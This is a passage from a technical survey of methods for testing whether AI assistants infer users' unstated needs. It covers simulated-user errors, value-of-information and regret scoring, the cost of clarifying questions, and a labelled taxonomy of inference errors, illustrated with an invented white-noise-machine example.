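An assistant that hasn't thought of counselling learns much less from a bare "No" because it can't arrive at counselling by ruling out the other options. Either rule is defensible, but under the generous one, a high score doesn't show that the assistant asks good questions.

A simulated user should never agree with an assistant's wrong guess. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this error, which it calls ungrounded confirmation. The simulated user fails if it says "yes" or "correct" when the assistant proposes a detail, such as an email address, that is wrong or missing from the script. It passes if it corrects the assistant or says that it is not sure. A judge model applies the check using both the script and the whole dialogue.

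In the white noise case, the same guess can lead to three dialogues that all end with a useless bedside machine:

| Reply to "Is this to help you sleep?" | Does the script support it? | Who made the error if the assistant then recommends a bedside machine? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, exactly." | no | the simulated user, by agreeing to a false detail |
| "Something soothing would be nice." | yes, if the rules allow vague replies | the assistant, by treating a vague reply as a yes |
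| "No, it's for work." | yes | the assistant, by ignoring a correction |

A scorer that looks only at the recommendation fails all three. But in the case of the careless "yes", the assistant guessed the most common purpose, checked its guess and believed the answer, roughly as a good shop assistant would. Counting this as wrong-need confirmation would be unfair, and it would favour assistants that never check their guesses, because they can't be misled in this way. If the scorer instead treats the user's agreement as evidence of success, assistants that put confident guesses to an agreeable user will look better than they are.

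### How often simulators break their script

Careless agreement is one of twelve errors that Zheng and colleagues looked for in simulated customers of an online shop. An ordinary simulator, in which a model reads its instructions and the conversation and then writes the next reply, made many of these errors. Adding a second step in which the model checks its own draft hardly helped. Their own simulator, also called ARGUS, did better. It keeps an ordered list of the customer's remaining goals, and at each turn the model must decide whether to add, remove or change a goal before it writes the reply.

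| Error, as a share of dialogues | Ordinary simulator | With self-check | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a detail not in the script | 8.0% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Invents facts | 16.1% | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| Reveals something too early or accepts a forbidden option | 44.8% | 42.8% | 21.7% |
| Mishandles an "if this happens, do that" instruction | 13.7% | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Withholds something it should have told | 3.7% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

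Early disclosure is probably the worst of these for a test of need inference, because it gives the assistant the information it was supposed to find out. Zheng and colleagues count a success as "illusory" if the simulator broke any of the twelve rules. By that measure, 33.6% of the assistant's successes with ARGUS were illusory, compared with 48.1–60.6% with the other simulators. One simulated traveller was supposed to ask for expensive hotels first and use price only to choose among those left. The traveller skipped the first step and picked the cheaper of two hotels, which happened to be the right one. The definition is strict, and some of these breaches surely made no difference to the result, so we can't conclude that half of the successes were undeserved.

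Simulators can also err by saying too little. Narasimhan and Karthik R. replaced their rule-based user with each of two language models, using the same rules and facts. The language models leaked secret requirements in at most 1.4% of runs, but they stated every fact available on request in only about half of the runs, compared with 84.7% for the rule-based user. DeepSeek's model had a success rate 10.2 points lower with one language model and 7.4 points lower with the other. The books and the assistant hadn't changed, so a gap of this size between two assistants tested with different simulators wouldn't show which assistant is better.

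The rule-based user also makes errors because it detects questions by matching keywords. It detected only 77% of general questions such as "Anything else?", but the two researchers estimate that all matching errors together changed success with mixed users by less than four points.

### Answers that go beyond the task

Any assistant that asks enough questions will eventually ask about something the script doesn't mention. In τ-Rec-Books, the user then has no preference. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule. It has a language model rewrite 74 web tasks, such as hiring a freelancer or booking a stay, in four versions, each worded as a different person would ask. The same model answers the assistant's questions. It is told to be truthful about the task and, when the task doesn't determine an answer, to answer as the person making the request plausibly would.

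Across nine assistants and 609 questions, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details absent from the task, and 9% conflicted with it. In one case, the assistant asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. A run with the original wording passed without the assistant asking a question. On average, assistants completed 14% of the task after an answer that conflicted with it and 29% after other answers.

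The instructions permit plausible additions, so the 78% is not an error rate. A person who mentions a budget when asked is behaving normally. But the checker still scores the result against the original task. One simulated older user replaced three named businesses with a request for a nearby gym. The assistant found one and satisfied the user, but failed every requirement of the original task. If the rules let a user add conditions, the scoring has to account for those added in the dialogue.

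An experiment by Li and colleagues with GPT-6 Astra shows how this mismatch can penalize an assistant for asking questions. They required the assistant to ask the user at least one question before acting. On the 36 tasks that involve an action, such as sending or booking something, its completion rate with the original, complete instructions fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five runs changed from success to failure and one from failure to success. In all five new failures, the simulated user replied with a condition that wasn't in the task, and the assistant followed it. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few tasks, but the simulator and the scoring rule caused those five failures. Someone who read only the totals might conclude that asking questions is harmful.

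### Users who cannot yet state their need

All these designs give the user a script with settled wishes, but some people don't have them when they begin. Narasimhan and Karthik R. report figures from 11,348 conversations in which people recommended films to each other. Those looking for a film stated 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin unprompted, 52% in answer to a question and 12% only after a suggestion. The figures can't show whether a suggestion reminded people of a wish they already had or gave them a new one.

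*DiscoverLLM* (2026) models a user whose intents start out vague and become concrete only when the assistant raises them. For example, the counsellor may never have thought about how a white noise machine is controlled, and so has no preference to give when asked. When the assistant mentions that one machine has a dial and another needs a phone app, the counsellor realises that an app would be a nuisance between appointments. With such a user, an assistant does better by showing contrasting options than by asking open questions, but a test that rewards only questions would give no credit for this.

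This kind of test still has a right answer. The tester has to decide beforehand that the counsellor will turn out to dislike apps, even though the user discovers this during the dialogue. Otherwise, the simulator would have no preference to make concrete.

*Beyond Expert Users* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences in dialogue. On this view, the counsellor might come to want the app if an assistant describes it first and explains that it can start the machine before the first client arrives, or the dial if an assistant begins with that instead. Neither preference existed at the start, so if the answer key is "no app", the first assistant would fail for a recommendation the user is happy with. But if the user's final opinion replaces the key, an assistant could earn full marks by talking people into whatever it recommends.

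Some of a user's needs are fixed before the dialogue, while other preferences form during it. The counsellor's clients, for example, need privacy whichever machine the assistant describes first, and a machine that stops after an hour won't provide it. A tester can score fixed needs against the script and open preferences against what the user said in the dialogue, after checking that the assistant described the options fairly. This assumes that someone can tell the two kinds apart in advance, which is easy for privacy and harder for a price limit of 60 dollars. The script also has to mark which is which, because in a transcript a preference that a person has just formed looks the same as a detail that a simulator has just made up.

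### Rules to write down before a run

For the white noise case, a complete set of rules might look like this.

| Situation | What the simulated counsellor does |
|---|---|
| Opening message | asks for a white noise machine and adds nothing |
| Question about place | says that it is for an office |
| Question about purpose | says that people in the waiting room must not overhear |
| Question about running time, controls or price | states that preference |
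| Several questions in one message | answers the first two |
| "Anything else?" | gives one preference not yet mentioned |
| Wrong guess | says no and mentions the office |
| Partly right guess, such as "to cover noise?" | agrees only to the part that the script supports |
| Question the script doesn't settle, such as colour | has no preference |
| Preference marked as not yet formed | states it only after seeing options that differ on it |

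Some of these choices are arbitrary. For example, having the simulated user answer only two questions per message discourages long questionnaires, but another limit might work as well. Testers need to set the rules before the first run, because once they have seen the results they may be tempted to pick rules that make them look sensible. They should also record what the assistant is told about the rules, how many turns it has, and whether the scorer applies conditions that the user adds.

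Where possible, a program should decide what the simulated user reveals and whether a guess is right, and the language model should only put the decision into words. Narasimhan and Karthik R. partly did this when they tried language models as users, since a program still accepted or rejected each book. A guess such as "Is it for somewhere people need to concentrate?" is harder to match to a hidden need. VagueBench's simulated user has a similar problem when it has to match questions to hidden units.

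### Auditing the transcripts

Even with good rules, someone has to check that the simulated user followed them. The auditor, a person or a model, needs the script, the rules and the transcript, and preferably doesn't know whether the assistant passed. The work goes reply by reply:

1. Mark each statement by the user as supported by the script, a permitted addition, an invention or a contradiction.
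2. For each "yes", write out exactly what the assistant had proposed and compare it with the script.
3. For each question by the assistant, check that the user gave everything the rules required.
4. For each fact revealed, check that the assistant had done what was needed to obtain it.

People should read a good sample of the "yes" replies themselves, because a judge model may be unreliable on them. Zheng and colleagues measured how closely two judge models agreed with human annotators, using a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement. On ungrounded confirmation, a Qwen model scored 0.935 and GPT-5.4 only 0.539. Their overall scores were much closer, at 0.812 and 0.748, so anyone who checked only those would have missed the problem.

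Zheng and colleagues suggest using only the dialogues in which the simulator made no error. This test is stricter, but it excludes long dialogues more often than short ones. If the simulator errs in 3% of its replies, independently each time, a dialogue with one reply has a 3% chance of exclusion, and a dialogue with ten replies has a chance of $1-0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. The remaining dialogues would therefore come disproportionately from assistants that ask few questions and from cases that need few. A better remedy is to replace the faulty reply with one that follows the rules and continue the conversation from there. If that is impractical, the tester can report scores with and without the faulty dialogues, together with the number excluded for each assistant.

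## Scoring whether the need was found and what the questions cost

The simplest score for a finished dialogue is the success rate, the share of cases in which the assistant correctly identifies the user's need. In the white noise case, the assistant succeeds if it identifies which of the three purposes the user has in mind. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the assistant asked one good question, asked ten, or made a lucky guess.

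### What a success rate hides

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, measured an assistant's success on three tasks: identifying a hidden object from yes-or-no answers in a game of 20 Questions, answering a question for a user with one to three unstated preferences, and summarising a text for a user with two or three such preferences. GPT-4o plays the user, who answers truthfully but volunteers nothing, and also acts as the judge.

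Tsaknakis and colleagues report success rates from 32% to 98%, though individual results in their tables range from 7% to 100%. Success depended more on the setting than on the model. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four assistants, all long superseded.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, assistant knows the object is a fruit | 65% | 93% |
| 20 Questions, same fruits, assistant doesn't know the topic | 7% | 45% |
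| Medical question, three preferences | 87% | 93% |
| Shopping question, three preferences | 17% | 50% |
| Summary of a physics paper, three preferences | 47% | 93% |
| Summary of a patent, three preferences | 44% | 80% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku found 90% of the fruits when it knew the topic and 7% when it didn't, so a success rate means little unless the tester also reports how many possibilities the assistant had to consider.

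The stopping rule also inflates these rates. After every exchange, the assistant drafts a complete answer outside the conversation, and the dialogue ends when the judge accepts a draft. The assistant never has to decide whether it knows enough, and in the two personalised tasks it gets up to ten attempts. Each attempt is also another chance for the judge to accept a bad draft. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad drafts, independently each time, an assistant that learns nothing will still succeed in $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of cases. Tsaknakis and colleagues had three Claude models check GPT-4o's work as a judge, and by majority vote GPT-4o had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

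They also report the average turn at which the assistant first succeeds, which reveals differences in how well assistants ask questions. For example, one user wants restaurants in Mumbai and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant style, then diet, and had the answer in three questions. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions of India, local dishes and festivals before asking about diet in its fifth question.

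Checking only the final answer doesn't detect lucky guesses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, report that a fairly small model answered 60–70% of cases correctly in a medical benchmark, MediQ, using only the incomplete opening information. They therefore record both whether the final answer is right and whether the facts the assistant collected leave only one possible answer, which they call final sufficiency. For example, suppose an animal that swims must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it has gills, it is the shark. If it doesn't, three animals remain, and an assistant that then answers "penguin" may be right but hasn't collected sufficient information.

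Models usually noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic puzzles with two missing facts, they guessed too few over four times as often as too many, and they often answered too early. For 12 of 14 models, a poor first question did little harm. Dialogues in which only the second question hit a relevant fact ended with enough information almost as often (within 5 percentage points) as those in which the first did. This supports scoring whole dialogues instead of single questions.

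It is harder to define sufficient information for needs than for puzzles, because the definition depends on a complete list of possibilities. The answer "in an office" settles the white noise case only because the case allows just three purposes. A real person in an office may have another purpose, such as concentrating.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the expected gain in success exceeds its cost to the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this idea, which is an old one in decision theory, into a rule for assistants. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the assistant assigns to the need $\theta$, and let $U(\theta,a)$ be the value of answer $a$ to a user with that need. Answering now is worth

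$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

A question $q$ may bring the reply $y$, after which the assistant holds the revised probabilities $b_y$. If the question costs $c$, its net value is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)-c.$$

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise it answers.

Suppose the three purposes of the white noise machine are equally likely, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering without asking anything has an expected score of 1/3. "Where will the machine stand?" distinguishes all three purposes and raises the expected score to 1, so it is worth asking if the penalty for asking is below 2/3. "How big is the room?" gets the same reply from every user, so it adds nothing. If 90% of users want the machine for sleep, answering immediately has an expected score of 0.9, and even a question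 that always reveals the purpose can add only 0.1.

Whether to ask another question depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. In one experiment by Dong and colleagues, identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, while each question subtracted 0.05 in both tasks. In their medical example, their method kept asking questions for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone had stopped.

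The method depends on probabilities estimated by the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked questions would have scored 0. If the probabilities were accurate, the method would do at least as well as that assistant on average, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The model therefore presumably overestimated how much its questions would help.

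Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same principle to open-ended questions and answers. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. In its question-answering version, it works like this at each turn:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
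2. The model drafts an answer and estimates how well it would serve each of the five hypothetical users.
3. It writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines every hypothetical user's reply, revises the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that too.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. A message is free up to a word limit that the user sets, and the cost then rises to 1 at twice the limit.
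5. It asks the best question if doing so is worth more than answering now.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, in dialogues that end with the assistant's answer. A judge scored correctness from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions per dialogue | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 |
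| REVOIR, tightest word limits | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limits | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Variant that only reduces uncertainty, loosest word limits | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary step-by-step prompting | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| Model that already has the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

A model that had the right answer scored only 0.619 when it put that answer in its own words, so questions could plausibly add at most about 0.12. REVOIR's first two questions added a third of this, and the next three or four added only 0.016. Ordinary prompting was about as accurate as REVOIR with tight limits but took twice as many questions, so REVOIR's advantage here is mainly that it asks fewer.

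The variant that only reduces uncertainty kept asking questions after the answers had stopped improving, which shows why learning about the user isn't a goal in itself. Similarly, asking the counsellor what kind of therapy they practise would reveal a lot about them without changing which machine they should buy.

On a second benchmark, ADAPT, the assistant prepares meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when REVOIR had no information about a person's preferences, it satisfied 49.5% of them, almost as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. Adding other people's preferences to the prompt as examples raised REVOIR's score to 56.0%. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%.

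Most tests end when the assistant answers, but a real user can object to the answer. If the counsellor can reject a bedside machine with "No, it's for work", guessing first may take the user less effort than answering questions, because some guesses will need no correction. REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct its answers, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was the only method in the comparison to adapt in this way. Guessing first makes sense only if the user notices the mistake and can still undo it, which is hard once the assistant has ordered the machine.

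### Regret against a reference strategy

*One More Turn, Less Regret* applies this trade-off to scoring. Each case in its benchmark, RegretBench, has an opening request, a list of candidate intents and the variables that distinguish them. If the request is about a contestant who could be a man or a woman, for example, the variable is gender. One of the candidates is the simulated user's intent, which is hidden from the assistant. The assistant may ask up to five questions in its own words. A parser matches each question to a variable or marks it as unsupported, and the simulated user's reply rules candidates in or out.

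The reward for a dialogue is

$$R = U - C - P.$$

Here $U$ is 1 if the assistant settles on the hidden intent and 0 otherwise. $C$ is a fixed deduction for each token (a word or part of a word) that the assistant produces. $P$ is the sum of the penalties for unsupported questions, questions asked after the intent is clear, and failing to answer within the limit. It also includes penalties for the user's refusals and vague, contradictory or off-topic replies, which is a little harsh, since the assistant doesn't produce them.

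**Regret** is the reference strategy's reward minus the assistant's. The reference is a planner that has the list of intents and variables and chooses among them directly. Normalised regret divides this by the most that clarification could have gained:

$$\frac{R_{\text{ref}}-R}{\max(R_{\text{ref}}-R_{\text{base}},\,\varepsilon)}$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ is the reward for the best immediate answer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A value of 0 means the assistant matched the reference, 1 means it did no better than the best immediate answer, and anything above 1 means it did worse.

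Suppose three assistants take the white noise case, with the three purposes equally likely. The first guesses at once, and its answer costs 0.02 in tokens. The second asks where the machine will stand and then answers, for 0.08 altogether. The third asks five wordy questions, which with the answer cost 0.40, and pays another 0.10 in penalties because its first question had already settled the matter. (The prices are invented.) With the second assistant as the reference, the scores are:

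| Strategy | Success | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1 |
| One good question | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Five questions | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The last two assistants have the same success rate, but by its reward the third is closer to the one that guessed.

Normalised regret can become very large when asking hardly helps. If 90% of users wanted to sleep, guessing would earn 0.88 and asking one good question would still earn 0.92. The assistant that asks five questions would behave as before, but its normalised regret would be 0.42/0.04, or 10.5. A few such cases can dominate an average, so testers should report plain regret as well.

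### What RegretBench found

The main comparison uses factual questions and a cooperative user. These are seven of the sixteen results, all for models that have since been replaced.

| Model | Success | Questions | Token cost | Reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
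| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.4% | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | −4.24 | 5.23 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right intent as often as GPT-4.1, but by normalised regret it did hardly better than an immediate answer.

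K2-Think V2 is the extreme case, with almost the same success rate as DeepSeek V4 Flash but a strongly negative reward. It asked about three times as many questions as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its token penalty was 33 times as large, so most of the lost reward came from the length of its turns. If the token count includes the reasoning that such a model writes before it replies, the score partly penalizes text that the user never has to read.

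The reference is also more demanding than it looks. Adding a model's reward to its regret gives the reference planner's reward, which is about 1.00 for nearly every model in the comparison, so the planner must be finding the right intent almost every time with almost nothing deducted. Every model in the table lost at least 0.10 for the tokens it used, so an assistant that has to write sentences can't realistically reach zero regret. The one-question reference in the white noise example is fairer because its score includes a deduction for the words it uses.

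RegretBench also includes users who answer vaguely or contradict themselves. With a contradictory user, Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.57 to 0.40. A little over half of the drop came from the cost of longer dialogues, about a quarter from lower success and the rest from penalties. For Llama 4 Maverick, nearly all of the extra work for the user would be missed by looking only at the success rate, which stayed at about 77% with all three kinds of user. Its average number of questions rose from 1.63 with the cooperative user to 2.03 with the vague one and 2.47 with the contradictory one.

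A separate part of RegretBench covers product search, where a request fits several products and the assistant has to find out which one the user wants. Normalised regret was 0.99 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.07 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast. By this measure, none of the three did noticeably better than the best immediate answer, and Grok did much worse. Grok asked 2.87 questions per dialogue and ended with a reward of −0.06.

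*One More Turn, Less Regret* acknowledges that the parser may mark a useful question as unsupported, that simulated users don't capture all real behaviour, and that regret depends on the planner and the penalty for asking questions. High-stakes uses may also need more confirmation than the reward allows.

RegretBench is also limited by its choice of cases, because it keeps a factual question only if a reader can see from the wording that it needs clarifying. It includes "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because several forts have that name, but leaves out "What is Neymar known for?" because almost everyone means the footballer. These are fair tests of ambiguity, but the wording of a request for a white noise machine does not show that anything needs clarifying. Apart from the 377 product searches, RegretBench is therefore weak evidence about whether an assistant can infer an unstated purpose.

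### Questions the assistant could have answered itself

A question has little value if the assistant can already find the answer. If an assistant can see that the counsellor's calendar is full of 50-minute client appointments at an office address, it should at least suspect what the machine is for. But it can't tell from the calendar how much the counsellor wants to spend.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that operates a simulated iPhone for an invented user, Jordan Avery, and receives a log of 3,051 past activities. Each of the 130 tasks omits details, some of which the agent can infer from the log and others that only the user can supply. For the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask about the time and the number of people.

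Ning and colleagues score an agent's questions on recall and precision. Some details can only come from the user. Recall is the share of these that the agent asks for, and precision is the share of the agent's requests that bring out one of them for the first time. An agent that asks "Which restaurant, and for how many people?" makes two requests, only one of them necessary, and never asks for the other necessary detail, the time. Its recall and precision are both 1/2.

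The seven agents asked very few questions. The table shows three of the agents. Two of these also ran with an added phase in which they had to look for gaps and ask about them before starting the task.

| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Recall | Precision | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
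| Claude Sonnet 5, question phase | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, question phase | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

Sonnet 5 with the question phase scored higher than Opus 5 without it. However, more than half of Sonnet 5's requests were unnecessary, so the improvement meant extra work for the user. VagueBench's units per asking turn measure something similar, but its users have no history that could make a question redundant.

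Giving agents more history helped them infer details but not judge when to ask. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant past activities, its score on details it could infer rose from 35% to 63%. But when the history was expanded from none to the full log, the agent asked fewer necessary questions as well as fewer redundant ones, and recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

The precision measure penalizes one kind of useful question. If the log suggests which restaurant the user wants and the agent asks "Harborline again?", the question counts as wasted, even though people's habits change. The measure also treats all redundant questions alike, whether the answer was easy to find or took an hour.

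Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, include the cost of searching in a mathematical model. Suppose the answer is somewhere in the records with probability $p$, and each search finds it with probability $\alpha$ if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$\frac{p\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

If $p$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, the first search succeeds 25% of the time. If it fails, the second succeeds 17% of the time, and if that fails too, the third succeeds 10% of the time. At some point asking makes more sense than searching again, and that point depends on the penalty for each search and each question.

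### Who sets the price of a question

In RegretBench, the tester sets the penalty for asking questions as a fixed amount per token. REVOIR lets the user set it through word limits. Neither amount is based on measuring how much people mind being asked, and Dong and colleagues likewise describe their constant penalty per question as a simplification.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the burden more closely. Each question adds one unit to a conversation's burden score, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. A judge model rates both qualities. Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. In 75% of the comparisons where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring. Most of this came from pointless questions. The number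 of words in the questions matched the annotators' choices only 57% of the time, barely above chance. This is weak evidence against measuring burden in tokens, because the paired conversations were already similar in length, which gave length little chance to matter.

A tester who doesn't want to decide how much to deduct for each question can report the deduction at which two assistants score equally. Suppose one assistant succeeds in 80% of cases with one question and another succeeds in 90% with three. The second gains 10 percentage points for two extra questions, so it is better if the deduction is less than 5 percentage points per question. Zhang and colleagues calculated a break-even figure of this kind for eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. Limiting the models to three questions lowered the average task score from 49.4 to 46.6 out of 100 and reduced the burden on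 the user by 36%. The limit is worthwhile for people who would give up more than about two points of task score to avoid one unit of burden.

Models differ widely in how well they ask, which the average doesn't show. On telephone-support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points over asking nothing, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points. A low limit therefore holds Astra back more than GPT-4.1. In the shopping tasks, the main problem was missed requirements rather than over-asking. Users withheld 7.1 requirements on average, and agents obtained only 31% of them even with no limit on questions.

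The penalty for a question also depends on what else the user is doing. Wang and colleagues apply separate penalties for interrupting someone, for the time taken to answer and for each period that a task remains unfinished. An agent can ask early and do other work while it waits. When several agents share one person, answering one question delays the others, and Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal. A fixed penalty per question suits a conversation with one assistant better than it suits a manager with ten agents.

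High stakes can justify a confirming question that would be a nuisance elsewhere. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the machine is for a counselling office, and asking "So this is to keep sessions private?" would remove the remaining doubt but carry a penalty of 0.06. If a right answer scores 1, asking adds only 0.05 to the expected score, which is less than the penalty, but if a right answer scores 10, it adds 0.50. A light sleeper can return the wrong machine, but a counsellor who relies on one may not learn for weeks that people in the waiting room can hear everything. RegretBench's reward gives 0 for any wrong intent, however harmful, and its penalties discourage a second check. For medical or legal uses, a tester should subtract points for harmful errors and stop penalising reasonable confirming questions.

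Questions may also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran an experiment in which 180 people made six everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. People who got questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a condition the user had stated. They were more likely to miss an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. This weakens the case for relying on corrections, because a user who has just answered a question is less likely to object to a bad answer. Simulated users who compare every answer with a script won't show the effect. To measure it, testers need real people and some answers with deliberate errors, as in this experiment.

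## Labelling errors, above all the confirmation of a wrong need

Success rates and regret measure how much an assistant lost on a case, but to fix the assistant, a developer also has to know what it did wrong. An assistant that never asked the counsellor anything needs a different fix from one that asked a good question and misread the answer. Someone has to read the transcripts and label the errors to tell these failures apart.

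### Six errors and their signs

The examples in this table come from the white noise case.

| Error | Definition | Sign in the transcript | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal answer | The assistant answers the words of the request and considers no purpose | The answer mentions no purpose and asks about none | It lists the five best-selling machines with their prices |
| Premature commitment | It settles on one need or solution while the dialogue still supports several | A recommendation fits one purpose, with no question or condition before it | "For a good night's sleep, buy this one" |
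| Wrong-need confirmation | It guesses a wrong need, takes the user's reply as agreement and proceeds | A guess, a reply, then a phrase such as "Great, so..." | It asks whether the machine is for sleep, reads "something soothing would be nice" as a yes and picks a bedside model |
| Over-inference | It attributes to the user a need or trait for which the dialogue gives no evidence | No earlier message supports a statement about the user | "Since your partner snores..." |
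| One of two needs missed | The user has two needs and the assistant serves one | The dialogue ends without returning to something the user mentioned | The counsellor also complains of traffic noise during sessions, and the assistant deals only with the waiting room |
| Old need kept after correction | The user corrects an assumed need, but the answer still depends on it | The assistant acknowledges the correction, and its answer has features that suit the old need | After "No, it's for work", it suggests an office machine with a one-hour sleep timer |

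The labels overlap, so labellers need rules for telling them apart. Premature commitment is assuming a purpose that the request makes plausible, such as sleep. If the assistant assumes something the request doesn't suggest, such as a snoring partner, the error is over-inference. An assistant that guesses wrongly, gets a clear "no" and changes course has made no error, because the guess was a way of finding out what the user needed. A literal answer is an error only when the request and the need differ.

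### Too little inference and too much

Literal answers are the easiest of the six errors to reduce, but the remedy can cause over-inference. In *AURA*, the system that answered literally met far fewer implicit needs than the other two, but partly because it had no tools to look up private facts, such as whether Lin Wei was busy. Of the two systems with these tools, the one with a separate step for inferring intent had its largest lead, 29 points, on questions such as "where is Lin Wei?" when the user wanted to know whether she was available.

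Human raters compared the two agents' answers and gave the agent with the extra step lower marks for factual accuracy. Its answers were nearly twice as long, and the paper concludes that the system says more with less support. A tester who scores answers only by how many implicit needs they cover will therefore reward an assistant for adding guesses.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured over-inference directly. Their benchmark, MirageBench, gives a model three facts about an invented person, usually a job and one or two hobbies. The model then does six tasks for that person, such as choosing a birthday present or describing their apartment. A judge model picks out each claim about the person and gives it one of four labels. If the counsellor had said only "I see clients in a small office", the labels would apply like this:

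| Label | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | restates what the user said | "You see clients at work." |
| Reasonable | goes one common-sense step further | "You want those conversations to stay private." |
| Stereotype | relies on what such people are supposedly like | "You'd enjoy the sound of a mountain stream." |
| Fabricated | has no basis | "One of your clients has complained." |

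The stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference. Across the 12 models, their share of all claims ranged from 35.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 48.7% (Qwen3-8B). The rate varied more between tasks than between models, from 27% for concrete tasks such as the present to 59% for imaginative ones such as the apartment. Describing an apartment from a job and a hobby requires invention, so the 59% reflects the task as much as the models. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, may also have been biased towards Claude Opus 4.6, which is from the same model family and had the second-lowest rate.

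MirageBench tests invented traits, not misread needs, so these percentages don't carry over to need inference, but its labelling rule does. The judge compares each claim with what the user revealed and counts a claim that goes too far as over-inference, even if it happens to match the user's hidden profile. Labellers of need inference should do the same. They know that the user is a counsellor, and without this rule they will be tempted to excuse an assistant that said so without evidence from the conversation.

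The assistant should not label its own errors. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge flagged 48.7%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it (a rank correlation of −0.60, though with so few models the true figure could be close to zero).

### Three routes to a confirmed wrong need

Wrong-need confirmation does more damage than an ordinary wrong guess because the assistant, having asked, stops checking what the user needs and bases everything afterwards on the wrong answer. This happens when the user agrees carelessly, when the assistant reads a vague or partial reply as agreement, or when the user doesn't correct a wrong assumption.

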